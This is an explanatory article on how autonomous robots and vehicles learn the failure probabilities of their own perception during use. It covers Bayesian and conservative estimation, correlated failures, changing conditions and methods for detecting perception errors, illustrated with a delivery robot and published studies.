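# How autonomous agents learn the failure rates of their own perception in use, and slow down while they learn

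## What does it mean for an agent to learn its own sub-competencies?

An autonomous agent, such as a delivery robot or a self-driving car, relies on many abilities to do its task, including detecting obstacles, working out where it is and telling carpet from tile. Each is a sub-competency, with its own probability of success in given conditions. An agent learns its sub-competencies when it estimates those probabilities from what happens while it works, and changes how it works to match. The abilities themselves need not improve. A robot whose camera misses one glass door in fifty can learn that rate accurately and drive accordingly, with the same camera and software as on its first day.

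An indoor robot that carries parcels around an office building might find obstacles with a stereo camera, which is two cameras side by side. Software looks for the same patch of surface in both images and computes its distance from how far the patch has shifted between them. The designers tested the robot among furniture and wooden doors, but the building where it now works has glass doors and long blank walls. A blank wall has no distinct patch to match, and a clean pane of glass mostly shows the room behind it.

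Researchers have recorded both problems on real robots. Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, ran two stereo programs on the same indoor scene. One missed a texture-less wall that the other found, and both mistook a reflection on the tiles for a hole in the floor. Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, sent a four-legged Spot robot to look for objects on a university floor. In two of 66 trials, its depth camera missed an office's glass wall, the planning software planned a path through it, and an operator stopped the robot before it reached the glass.

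Newer software handles blank walls better. *Omni-IGN* (2026), a paper on indoor drones, reports that learned stereo gives usable depth even on columns with little texture. Glass remains harder. The mapping system in *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines camera and laser evidence. It covered 85 percent of the glass in nine building-scale scenes, but a robot can still drive into the rest.

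### The terms, on this robot

An encounter is one occasion when the robot uses a sub-competency, such as one approach to one glass door. A five-second approach at 30 frames a second yields 150 images, but they count as one encounter because they all show the same pane in much the same light.

A perception error is a wrong output of a perception component. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), a template for safety arguments about self-driving cars, counts a frame as a misperception if the component's output C(x) for image x differs from the correct output T(x). Many misperceptions do no harm. Failing to detect a distant vehicle may not matter, but the same error close by can cause a crash. Salay and colleagues therefore group errors into patterns, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30 percent of the frames, and ask which patterns lead to a crash in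 each driving situation. For the same reason, a component's failure probability is the chance of a harmful wrong output in one encounter.

A task failure is a failure of the whole delivery. If the delivery robot misses a glass door to its left while driving straight on, it has made a perception error, but the parcel still arrives. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) separates catastrophic failures, such as a collision, from failures that a person can fix, such as a robot stuck in front of an obstacle that does not exist.

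The robot's fast mode is its normal way of driving, for example at one metre per second without stopping. A cautious mode takes more time or reduces the robot's reach, but lowers the chance or the harm of failure. For example, the robot might drive at half speed, stop in front of a suspected door to look again, or call a person. The robot's operational data are the images, positions, outcomes and human interventions it logs during its real work.

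### Why testing beforehand does not settle the matter

Failure probabilities measured in a laboratory are a poor guide to how often a robot's perception will fail in use, because they vary between places and even between parts of a building. Chua's robot found its target in 19 of 33 trials from one starting point and in 11 of 33 from another on the same floor. Luck may explain some of that gap, but both glass incidents and all five entries into off-limits areas happened in trials from the second starting point. *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (Pushparaju, Mattam and Arab, 2026) reports similar variation for a time-of-flight camera, which measures depth by timing the return of its own light. The camera gave no valid depth for an average of 45 percent of its pixels over a recording of one corridor, and for 78 percent in a stretch full of polished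 floor and glass doors.

Designers also cannot list every cause of failure in advance. In *The STRANDS Project*, Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016) ran service robots in offices and a care home for a combined 104 days and concluded that no one can anticipate every situation such a robot will meet. In the 2015 deployments, getting stuck on carpet led to 263 recovery attempts, of which 16 worked. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues partly avoid this problem by specifying only the classes of failure in advance, which differ in how hard they are to recover from. One class is "collision", which a textureless surface, a very small object or a misread terrain type can cause, and these causes vary from building to building.

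Serious failures are also rare, so measuring how often they happen takes many trials. If the camera misses one glass door in 500, a test with 100 doors will show no misses about four times in five. The problem is much worse for road vehicles. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) puts the accident rate to beat, that of an average German driver, at around one per 100,000 hours, and judges it impractical to demonstrate such a rate by test driving before mass deployment. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) warns that even developers who try to be careful may overestimate a system's competence from early tests.

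### From components to the whole delivery

Suppose a delivery needs three things to go right: the robot detects one glass door (probability 0.98), detects one blank wall (0.99) and keeps track of its position (0.995). If the three are independent, the delivery succeeds with probability

0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 0.965.

For small failure probabilities, adding them up gives nearly the same answer, 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.035. Repeated steps can lower the chance of success considerably. With ten glass doors on the route, it falls to 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, even if nothing else goes wrong. In *Can You Do This?*, Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues (2020) proposed a framework in which a robot estimates its chance of completing a task before, during and after the attempt. As Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, the framework's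 estimates for complex tasks rest on given probabilities for the elementary steps, so a wrong figure for one step makes the estimate for the whole task wrong too.

The product rule holds only if failures at different steps are independent. In general, each factor after the first has to be the probability that the step succeeds *given that* all earlier steps did. If low sun blinds the camera to every door on 2 percent of runs, and the camera misses none on the others, the miss rate per door is still 2 percent, but 98 percent of ten-door deliveries succeed instead of 82 percent. Dependence raises the average success rate here, although the camera misses every door on the runs that fail.

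A backup sensor adds less safety if it tends to fail in the same situations as the main one. Suppose the camera misses 2 percent of glass doors and a separate collision sensor misses 5 percent. If the failures are independent, both miss the same door once in 1,000 encounters. But if the collision sensor also relies on light, it may miss half of the doors that the camera misses, and then both fail once in 100 encounters. Something like this seems to have happened to Chua's robot, Spot, whose built-in collision detection also failed to react in both glass trials. Two trials at what appears to be the same office wall are thin evidence, and the operator stepped in before contact, so the collision detection might still have reacted at the last moment. Even so, multiplying the two miss rates for that robot would be unjustified. The count of two in 66 also doesn't give a failure probability for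 glass, because the 66 are trials, not encounters with glass.

Whether a task fails also depends on the agent's surroundings. In Popov and colleagues' model of a self-driving car, the perception system detects a hazard, misses it or detects it late. Some missed hazards resolve themselves, as when the car in front speeds up again, and some detected ones still end in an accident because the car cannot avoid it. A task failure rate calculated from component figures alone would leave out both effects.

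### The learning loop

The robot gets from a first guess to a usable estimate by repeating the same few steps:

1. It acts, for instance by making a delivery past four glass doors.
2. It records its images, speed and position, every bumper contact and every occasion on which a person stepped in.
3. It scores the components. For each door, it compares the stereo output with a more trustworthy account of what was there, such as a reading from a better sensor.
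4. It updates its estimate of each failure probability.
5. It chooses a mode or a route for the next approach, and acts again.

Planners in this field commonly use a stochastic shortest path model to make the choice in the last step. The model has states (places on the map, plus failure states such as "stuck"), actions (drive to the next place, or recover), a cost for each action, and the probabilities that an action leads to each state, including the failure states. Solving it gives a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state to reach the goal at the lowest expected cost.

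If the direct corridor takes 60 seconds and has a glass door that stops the robot with probability 0.02, and recovery takes 600 seconds, the expected time is 60 + 0.02 × 600 = 72 seconds, which is faster than an 80-second detour. If the estimated probability rises to 0.05, the expected time through the corridor becomes 90 seconds and the detour is faster. In the approach of Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, the robot revises the failure probabilities for a stretch of the map after each trip along it, and the planner then uses the new values.

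Basich and colleagues' model adds a level of autonomy to each state and action, from full manual control, through asking for approval and driving under supervision, to driving alone. The agent learns how people respond at each level from their approvals, refusals and overrides. It must get permission before it tries a level that its rules currently forbid, which seems a sensible limit on a system that adjusts its own autonomy. *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026) describes robots whose logs yield a failure probability for each assembly step. A planner could use these probabilities to add an extra camera check at the risky steps, but engineers still make those changes by hand.

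Caution reduces harm now and provides better evidence for later. At half speed, the robot hits an undetected pane with a quarter of the kinetic energy, and an operator has twice as long to react. Popov and colleagues' model for cars similarly counts an accident as serious only above 15 metres per second. A robot that stops and looks again can check its first view against a second, and one that survives a light bump can log the miss and keep collecting data. Slower driving can also sharpen the images. Before Chua and colleagues adjusted their detection thresholds, motion blur and camera distortion made their robot overlook objects as large as wheelie bins. The robot should keep a separate estimate for each mode because its miss rate changes with speed.

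### Chance and lack of data

Before its first glass door, the robot might treat any miss probability from almost zero to 10 percent as plausible. This distribution over possible values is the prior. After 200 doors and four misses, values near 2 percent fit the record far better than values near 10 percent, and the updated distribution is the posterior. The prior matters most when the robot has seen few doors. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues give every stretch of a new map the same preset failure probability, so at the first glass door their robot depends on what its camera-based failure predictor can recognise.

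A robot that knows its camera misses exactly 2 percent of doors still cannot tell whether it will miss the next one. That uncertainty comes from chance, so more data will not remove it, though a better sensor or a slower approach might reduce it. A robot that has met only three doors is also uncertain about the rate itself, which could be 2 percent or 20. This second uncertainty comes from lack of data, and it shrinks as the robot checks the camera's results at more doors.

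*Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), from the US military's research agency DARPA, gives the example of a rider who must pick one of two self-driving cars for a rainy night. One distinguishes people from objects with 90 percent accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other is 99 percent accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times. The first car's error rate is high but well established. The second car's record contains about one error, so one more would double its measured error rate. The second car is still the better choice on these numbers, because even three times its measured error rate would be far below the first car's 10 percent. The short record would matter much more if the rider needed an error rate below one in 1,000, because fewer than 100 tries cannot establish that.

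Researchers call uncertainty from chance aleatoric and uncertainty from gaps in knowledge epistemic, and often apply the terms to a single output of a perception system. In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, Rabiee and Biswas (2023) class the uncertainty in stereo depth on textureless objects as epistemic, because the matching method's assumptions do not hold there. By making more deliveries, a robot can learn how often and where a fixed matching program fails, even though the program itself will not get better at handling a blank wall.

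### Where the work comes from

The subject grew out of several lines of research that only partly share a vocabulary. One is long-term autonomy, where Hawes and colleagues wanted robots that run for weeks and become more robust by learning from that experience. Another is work on automated cars. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017) arranges a vehicle's abilities in a graph, in which the measured performance levels of component abilities feed into the abilities that depend on them.

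In January 2019 DARPA announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, now complete, to develop systems that continuously assess their own performance and report it to the people working with them. According to DARPA's *CAML* page, such a system should be able to identify the conditions under which it learned its abilities and the situations to which its strategies apply. According to UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* (2020), the University of Texas at Austin joined in 2020 with the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Charles River Analytics to study how robots can model the competence of their own perception in new environments. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, most of them at those two universities, had DARPA funding for their path planner.

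Robotics researchers also write about "self-assessment" or "proficiency". Cao and colleagues say that to assess itself, a robot needs algorithms that can do the task, a standard of acceptable performance, and an estimate of its own performance to compare with that standard. Learning failure probabilities supplies only the estimate, so someone still has to decide whether missing one door in fifty is acceptable.

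Methods also differ in when the agent assesses itself. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, argue that an assessment made before a mission soon becomes outdated in a changing environment, for instance when debris falls across the route. Repeating the full assessment constantly takes too much computing, so their robot compares its observations with its model's predictions and reassesses itself only when the two diverge.

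## How can an agent estimate a failure probability by counting?

To estimate how often its camera misses glass doors, the delivery robot counts the doors it detected and the doors it missed, then adds these counts to its designers' prior. If the robot has not missed any doors, the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

### Counting per encounter

The usual prior for an unknown probability p is a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a+b). One can read a as a number of imaginary misses and b as a number of imaginary detections, so Beta(1, 19) has a mean of 5 percent and carries as much weight as 20 doors. Each real miss then adds one to a, and each real detection adds one to b. If the robot misses 2 of its first 50 doors, the posterior is

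Beta(1 + 2, 19 + 48) = Beta(3, 67),

with a mean of 3/70, or 4.3 percent. This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate:

(20/70) × 5% + (50/70) × 4% ≈ 4.3%.

Beta(3, 67) puts 95 percent of its probability between about 0.9 and 10 percent. The prior's range was about 0.1 to 18 percent, so fifty doors have narrowed the range, but its upper end is still about ten times its lower end.

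In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) start from the same weighted average for an underwater robot whose actions can have more than two outcomes. They use the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution by keeping one count per outcome. The delivery robot could use it to keep separate counts of the doors it detects in time, detects late and misses.

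### Counting per hour

Some failures have no natural encounter. The robot can lose track of its position at any moment, so it makes more sense to count losses per hour. The standard model is a Poisson process, in which failures occur independently at a constant rate, and the usual prior for that rate is a Gamma distribution. If the designers expect a rate of λ₀ and trust it as much as t₀ hours of data, and the robot then has n failures in t hours, the new estimate is

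(t₀ × λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t).

Suppose the prior estimate is 0.01 failures per hour, with the same weight as 100 hours of data. After the robot runs for 300 hours without a failure, the estimate is (1 + 0)/(100 + 300) = 0.0025 per hour, or one failure in 400 hours. Under the posterior, there is still a 5 percent chance that the true rate is above 0.0075 per hour. The 1 in the numerator comes from the prior, and the 0 is the number of failures observed.

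### Why a clean record proves so little

If the camera misses each door independently with probability p, the probability of no misses in n doors is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 doors without a miss show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the miss probability is below about 1 percent. A robot that passes 40 doors a day would need 3,000 doors without a miss, or 75 days, to show that it is below 0.1 percent. One miss among the 300 doors raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

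The numbers for cars are far larger. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more often than human drivers, according to a RAND Corporation study described in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). Human drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013, and setting 3/n equal to that rate and solving for n gives the same 275 million miles.

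"95 percent confidence" that the miss rate is below 1 percent means that a camera with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. This is different from a 95 percent probability that the miss rate is below 1 percent, because calculating a probability for the miss rate itself requires a prior. The table gives the mean estimate from four priors after two different records.

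| Prior | Prior mean | 2 misses in 50 doors | 0 misses in 300 doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all values equally likely | 50% | 5.8% | 0.33% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior, a common default | 50% | 4.9% | 0.17% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 4.3% | 0.31% |
| Beta(0.1, 1.9) | 5% | 4.0% | 0.033% |

After two misses, the highest estimate is about 1.4 times the lowest. After no misses, it is ten times the lowest, even though the robot has seen six times as many doors. With no misses, the estimate is a/(a + b + n), so the numerator comes entirely from the prior. The last two priors have the same mean and differ only in how many doors' worth of evidence they count as, and designers have no good way to choose that number.

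### Taking the least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the need to choose a single prior. Engineers state only the few beliefs they can defend, and the result is calculated from the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

Suppose the robot's engineers are 90 percent confident, from tests and from similar robots, that the camera misses at most 0.1 percent of doors. They have no view on how the remaining 10 percent is spread, and they want to claim a miss probability of at most 1 percent. Zhao, Salako and colleagues prove that the least favourable prior for such a claim has only two points. For a clean record, 90 percent of the belief sits at exactly 0.1 percent, the worst value it allows. The other 10 percent sits just above 1 percent, where a camera that fails the claim is most likely to produce a clean record. After n clean doors, the confidence in the claim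 is

0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ).

It reaches 95 percent after 83 doors, compared with 299 under the 3/n rule. If the engineers had started only 10 percent confident, they would need 569 doors. Starting confidence has a similar effect in the paper's own example, which is about cars. To claim that a car kills no more often than human drivers do, engineers need 69 million miles without a death if they begin 90 percent confident that it is a hundred times safer, and 476 million if they begin 10 percent confident.

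So the conservative method sometimes requires less testing than the classical one, but only because of the prior confidence, which somebody has to justify. For cars, Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify separately, such as one that stops the car. A camera's ability to see glass in an unfamiliar building has no comparable support, so 90 percent confidence seems hard to defend. The method also cannot support a claim of a miss probability below 0.1 percent, however many clean doors the agent records, because nothing the engineers said rules out a probability of exactly 0.1 percent.

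After one miss, the least favourable prior puts the 90 percent at the lowest miss probability the engineers consider possible, because a miss is least likely there and so counts most heavily against their belief. If that lowest value is 1 in 100,000, the robot needs 764 encounters, including the miss, to support the claim that 83 clean ones supported before. The number is this high partly because the engineers said so little. If they can also rule out values below 1 in 10,000, it falls to 539. For cars, Zhao, Salako and colleagues work through a record with 43 deaths, where the conservative method requires 79 billion miles and a uniform prior requires 6.4 billion.

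The worst-case prior for one question may not be the worst case for another. Engineers who want a cautious estimate of the average failure rate must work out the worst-case prior again. If they reuse the one above, their estimate will be too optimistic.

### Intervals for a whole mission

*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) uses a lower and an upper estimate of each rate to make a prediction for the whole mission. Its framework has separate estimators for events that have never happened and events that happen regularly.

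Major failures count as never-seen events even on a robot that has had some, because engineers change the robot after each one and the old count no longer applies. Successes at difficult one-off tasks also count as never-seen events. Engineers divide the possible rates into bands and assign a probability to each, for example 90 percent to rates below 0.001 per hour and 10 percent to anything higher. If the true rate is λ, the chance of t hours without the event is e^(−λt). After t hours without the event, the estimator computes the mean rate under every prior that matches the band probabilities, and keeps the lowest and highest results.

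For the two bands in this example, the framework's quick formula gives an upper estimate of 0.0051 per hour after 10 clean hours, 0.0015 after 100 and 0.0011 after 1,000. The estimate then stops falling, because it cannot go below the top of the trusted band divided by the confidence in that band (0.001/0.9). The lower estimate is zero throughout. As with the conservative method for encounters, a clean record cannot bring the upper estimate much below the figure the engineers were already willing to defend.

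For regular events, the estimator uses the hourly update but accepts a range for each part of the prior. Suppose experts put the rate at which the robot loses its position between 0.005 and 0.02 per hour, and trust this as much as 50 to 200 hours of data. After 3 failures in 300 hours, the most extreme combinations give

lower: (200 × 0.005 + 3) / (200 + 300) = 0.008,
upper: (200 × 0.02 + 3) / (200 + 300) = 0.014.

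If the robot instead fails 15 times in those 300 hours, its observed rate of 0.05 is well outside what the experts expected. The estimates become 0.032 and 0.046, and the interval is more than twice as wide. An ordinary Gamma update would combine the prior and the data into one figure without showing that they disagree.

These intervals then go into a model of the mission called a continuous-time Markov chain, which is a set of states with a rate for each possible move between them. If the rates out of a state add up to R, the robot leaves that state within time t with probability 1 − e^(−Rt), and the probability that it makes a particular move is that move's rate divided by R. With an interval in place of each uncertain rate, a program called a model checker computes a range for quantities such as the probability that the mission fails. The robot can then reject a plan if any part of that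 range breaks a safety limit.

The case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects six chains mooring floating wind turbines and cleans those with too much marine growth. A cleaning attempt can succeed, fail harmlessly or cause catastrophic damage. Harmless failures happen regularly. The prior estimate of their rate is about 0.016 to 0.018, and it is given as much weight as 10 to 20 units of observation time. Catastrophic damage has never happened, and the engineers are about 88 percent sure that its rate is below one or two in 100 million. The vehicle should clean as many chains as it can, but it must keep the probability of mission failure at or below 5 percent and stay within its remaining energy.

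At the third chain, every plan met both limits, and the vehicle chose one that cleaned the most chains, but its first attempt failed. After updating, it had to drop that plan and picked at random among three others that tied for the most chains. The second attempt also failed, which ruled out two more plans, and the third succeeded. By the time it reached the last chain, the vehicle had cleaned three chains, skipped one and found one that needed no cleaning. In another example, three failures on one chain widened the predicted ranges until no plan met the limits, and the vehicle moved on. The model checker used almost all the computing time, which roughly doubled with each additional chain still ahead, from 32 plans at the second chain to 64 at the first.

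The loop evidently works in simulation, but the study does not test whether the intervals contain the true rates. The 2018 paper allows a partial check, because Zhao, Robu and colleagues simulated an underwater vehicle that searches for a valve panel and turns its valves, so they knew the true probabilities. At its first speed setting, the vehicle found the panel on 85 of 1,566 search steps over 49 missions. The interval was 4.7 to 6.2 percent, and the true value was 5 percent. For catastrophic failure, which never occurred, they assumed 90 percent confidence that it was impossible. Their conservative estimate was 3.2 in 100,000, about three times the true value. However, one of the seven intervals for ordinary events, 0.14 to 0.32 percent, did not contain the true value of 0.1 percent.

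Such a miss is unsurprising because the interval covers the estimates that different priors would give but not chance variation in the count. The delivery robot's 3 failures in 300 hours gave an interval of 0.008 to 0.014 failures per hour. With the same count, a single Gamma prior with a mean of 0.01, weighted like 100 hours of data, puts 95 percent of the probability between 0.003 and 0.022. An engineer who treats the narrower interval as the range of plausible rates will be overconfident.

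### When encounters are not independent

The calculations so far assume that encounters are independent. Suppose the robot's 300 failure-free door encounters came from 30 trips past ten doors each, and the light on each trip determines whether the camera detects all ten doors or none. The 300 encounters then provide only as much information as 30 independent ones, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

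Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that even a small doubt about whether runs are independent can cancel the evidence from a very long record. Their model has two unknowns, the probability x that any one run fails and the probability λ that a run fails if the previous one failed. The runs are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is larger. Engineers state how confident they are that λ is larger, and the conservative method takes that confidence as an input.

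In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. Assuming the runs are independent, the 99 percent bound on its failure probability is 4.7 in 100,000. If the engineers hold a 0.35 percent prior belief that the runs are positively dependent, the bound rises to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher. The least favourable prior assigns that 0.35 percent to a system whose runs either all succeed or all fail. Such a system has the same high probability of a clean record however many tests are run, while a good system with a small failure probability becomes steadily less likely to stay clean as the tests go on. A longer clean record is therefore stronger evidence that the runs are dependent, so the engineers' confidence in the system first rises and then falls.

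Oddly, a few failures can help, because a mixture of failures and successes rules out perfect dependence. With enough further successes, confidence can then approach certainty. Confidence also keeps rising, though not to certainty, if the engineers have good reason to think that the system might have no faults at all, as with simple protection software in a nuclear plant but not with a camera that has to recognise glass.

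Perfect dependence is an extreme assumption for a mobile robot, which meets different doors in different light. But its encounters may resemble each other more than the designers realise, perhaps because deliveries run only in the morning or every door on the route has a visible frame. Salako and Zhao recommend looking for evidence against such explanations before trusting a long run without failures. The robot can help by spreading its encounters over different times and places, and by counting trips as well as doors. Engineers should also check that the robot would notice a miss, since a scoring fault can also produce a record with no failures.

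Dependence between sensors raises a similar problem. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind a BMW system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams. In its simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Starting from a uniform prior, their estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate, so counting each sensor's misses separately requires about a hundredth as much data.

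The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose heavy rain falls in 1 percent of encounters, each sensor then misses one pedestrian in ten, and no sensor ever misses in dry weather. Each sensor's overall miss rate is 0.1 percent, which is consistent with the counts. But at least two sensors fail together in 2.8 of every 10,000 encounters, over 90 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Werling and colleagues account for this by explicitly modeling shared causes such as rain, which can affect both how far the sensors see and how well the brakes grip.

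### When conditions change

Counting is also reliable only if conditions stay the same. If the lens gets dirty or the building replaces its blinds with bare glass, the old record no longer describes what the robot faces. Suppose the robot misses 20 of its first 1,000 doors and then, with a scratched lens, misses 10 of the next 100. A simple count gives a failure rate of 30/1,100, or 2.7 percent, but the current rate is probably closer to 10 percent.

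When the designers can name the condition, the natural solution is to keep separate counts, such as one for daylight and one for dusk. Splitting the data weakens the bound for each condition: 300 encounters without a failure, divided evenly among six conditions, support an upper bound of only about 6 percent in each. As a compromise, the agent can use the overall estimate as a weak prior for every condition. Suppose the robot with the posterior mean of 4.3 percent then misses 3 of 10 doors at dusk. Adding those to the common count raises the estimate to 7.5 percent for all conditions. A separate dusk count, with 4.3 percent as a prior worth 20 doors, gives 13 percent for dusk and leaves the daylight estimate unchanged.

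For changes that nobody can name in advance, the robot can discount old data. Before each new door, it multiplies its stored counts by a factor slightly below one. With a factor of 0.98, the counts never total more than about 50 doors. After the 100 doors with the scratched lens, the estimate would be around 9 percent. But the robot discounts its successes too, so however many doors it passes without an error, it cannot support an upper bound on the failure rate below about 6 percent. Discounting therefore suits errors that happen often enough to track, and is nearly useless for the rare ones that matter most for safety.

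The robot can also look for the moment when the rate changed and restart the count there, instead of forgetting continuously. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues suggest combining this change-point detection with their estimator for regular events. Detection also depends on observing failures. If a miss probability jumps from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the robot will pass 100 doors on average before the first miss provides any evidence of the change.

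The widening intervals can also serve as an alarm. In the valve-turning simulation, the vehicle normally got out of low visibility with a probability of 0.3 per step. Zhao, Robu and colleagues argue that a large body of muddy water would change that probability, and that the interval would then keep widening during the mission. If the vehicle's sensors failed to notice the mud, several estimates should conflict with their priors at once, because the vehicle would go on searching at the wrong speed and find nothing. They don't report a test of either case.

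Engineers can at least anticipate a move to a new place. Zhao, Salako and colleagues extend the conservative method to a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough for the claim in their earlier example, and now moves to another. If the engineers are certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further miles there. If they are 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80 percent sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million for the first city because the engineers were 90 percent confident that the car was very safe there, but are only 80 percent confident that the new city is no more dangerous than the first.

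Past a certain point, more clean miles in the first city increase the number required in the second. An extremely good record makes it more likely that the first city is unusually easy, in which case the record is weak evidence about the second. The same problem would arise for a robot that moves to a new office building after a clean year in another.

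## How does an agent find out that its perception was wrong?

To count its misses, the delivery robot has to detect when its camera has missed a door. It cannot do this at the moment of the miss, because the camera output it relies on shows a clear path. The evidence has to come from another sensor, a collision, a person, or a later, closer look at the same spot. Each of these sources fails to reveal some errors, and the robot counts an error that none of them reveals as a success.

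### Checking against a better sensor

A supervisory sensor is a better or different sensor whose readings engineers treat as the truth. Rabiee and Biswas put a Kinect depth camera on a small wheeled robot with stereo cameras and drove it by joystick through several buildings and outdoors. Afterwards, their software laid a grid of points on the ground in front of the robot and used each system separately to check whether the space within 10 centimetres of each point was free. The software labelled a point a stereo miss if only the Kinect found an obstacle there, and a false alarm if only the stereo program did. A drive of 1.4 kilometres gave about six million labelled image patches, enough to train a model that predicts stereo errors, although the patches came from far fewer encounters.

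In their later paper on introspective perception, Rabiee and Biswas suggest putting expensive sensors on only a few robots in a fleet. The supervisor can also be software that is too slow to steer by, such as a program that reconstructs a building in three dimensions from many overlapping images. The software can check the stereo output after the trip.

The supervising sensor's weaknesses limit the labels. Sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared camera, so Rabiee and Biswas could collect outdoor labels only when there was little sun. A miss rate from such data is little evidence of the miss rate in glare. Infrared depth cameras also detect glass poorly, and the one on Chua and colleagues' robot missed a glass wall. An ultrasonic sensor would suit the delivery robot better, because sound reflects off glass.

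Many companies have people label recorded images instead, but people make mistakes too. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) identified 18 recurring types of labelling error in a study of six companies and four research institutes, including omitted edge cases and poorly synchronised sensors. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) describes a system that estimates vehicle dimensions with a vision-language model, an AI model that handles both images and text. The researchers examined the system's largest apparent errors and traced a small number to faulty human labels, even though the labellers had lidar (laser distance measurements) to help them.

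Label errors matter most when real errors are rare. If the camera misses 10 doors in 10,000 and the labellers wrongly mark another 10 as missed, half of the recorded misses are false. Engineers can recheck the 20 recorded misses by hand, but finding misses that the labellers overlooked would require checking the other 9,980 doors.

### Collisions and interventions

If the robot bumps into a pane where its camera showed clear space, the camera was wrong. *Learning Long-Range Perception Using Self-Supervision from Short-Range Sensors and Odometry* (Nava, Guzzi and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier project that used drone crashes this way. The researchers labelled every image from around the time of a crash as showing a nearby obstacle, and every other image as not showing one. Some of those other images may be mislabelled, since a drone can narrowly pass an obstacle without hitting it.

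Human interventions are more common than crashes and do less damage. In the path planner of Rabiee and colleagues, a person or a supervisory sensing unit sends a signal that identifies the class of failure. If this signal is the robot's first evidence about a stretch of the map, the planner raises its estimated probability of that failure there from a small preset value to a constant set by the designers. With a constant of 0.9, the planner would treat a corridor as almost impassable after one press of the stop button, until later trips lowered the estimate.

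That is a strong response to a signal that can have other causes. An operator may stop the robot to let somebody pass, or stop it two metres from a door that the robot would have detected at one metre. Operators also ignore errors that do no harm.

Car logs show how misleading human reactions can be. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, analysed 39,800 seconds of difficult driving in 13 car models with lane keeping assist, which helps steer the car and shows the driver whether it detects the lane markings. They compared this display with the confidence of a separate camera system on the same road. In "silent" seconds, the car displayed "detected" while the other system had low confidence. Drivers steered hard within three seconds of 27 percent of the silent seconds, compared with 6 percent of the seconds when both systems detected the lane.

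The drivers were mostly steering through sharp turns, though they appeared to be correcting the car. The difference disappeared once Yang and colleagues accounted for the steering that the road required. A program that labelled every hard turn of the wheel as a correction would have recorded many bends as perception errors.

### Hindsight

A robot often gets a better view of an object a few seconds after its first, and it can use the later view to label the earlier images. Nava and colleagues did this with a small robot that had a camera and five forward-facing proximity sensors with a range of 5 to 10 centimetres. If the robot recorded an image, drove 20 centimetres straight ahead and then detected something with its proximity sensors, the software labelled the earlier image "obstacle 20 centimetres ahead". It did this for every distance from 0 to 30 centimetres, and 90 minutes of unattended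 driving in ten settings produced 50,000 training examples.

Nava and colleagues used the labels to train a new obstacle detector, but an agent can also use them to score an existing one. If the delivery robot's ultrasonic sensor detects a pane one metre away, the software can check whether the camera had placed it five metres away.

The robot gets no label for places it never reaches, and its perception influences where it goes. It tends to drive on towards a door it has missed and to turn away from one it has detected. Suppose it passes 100 doors and misses four, and later close readings label all four missed doors but only half of the 96 detected ones. Among the labelled doors, the miss rate is 4/52, or 7.7 percent, almost twice the true rate of 4 percent. False alarms are undercounted, because a robot that detours around a reflection never finds out that the floor there was solid.

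Whenever Nava and colleagues' robot met an obstacle, it backed off 30 centimetres and approached again, in five different directions, to collect extra views. A delivery robot has less time for this, but it could slowly approach a random sample of the places it would normally avoid.

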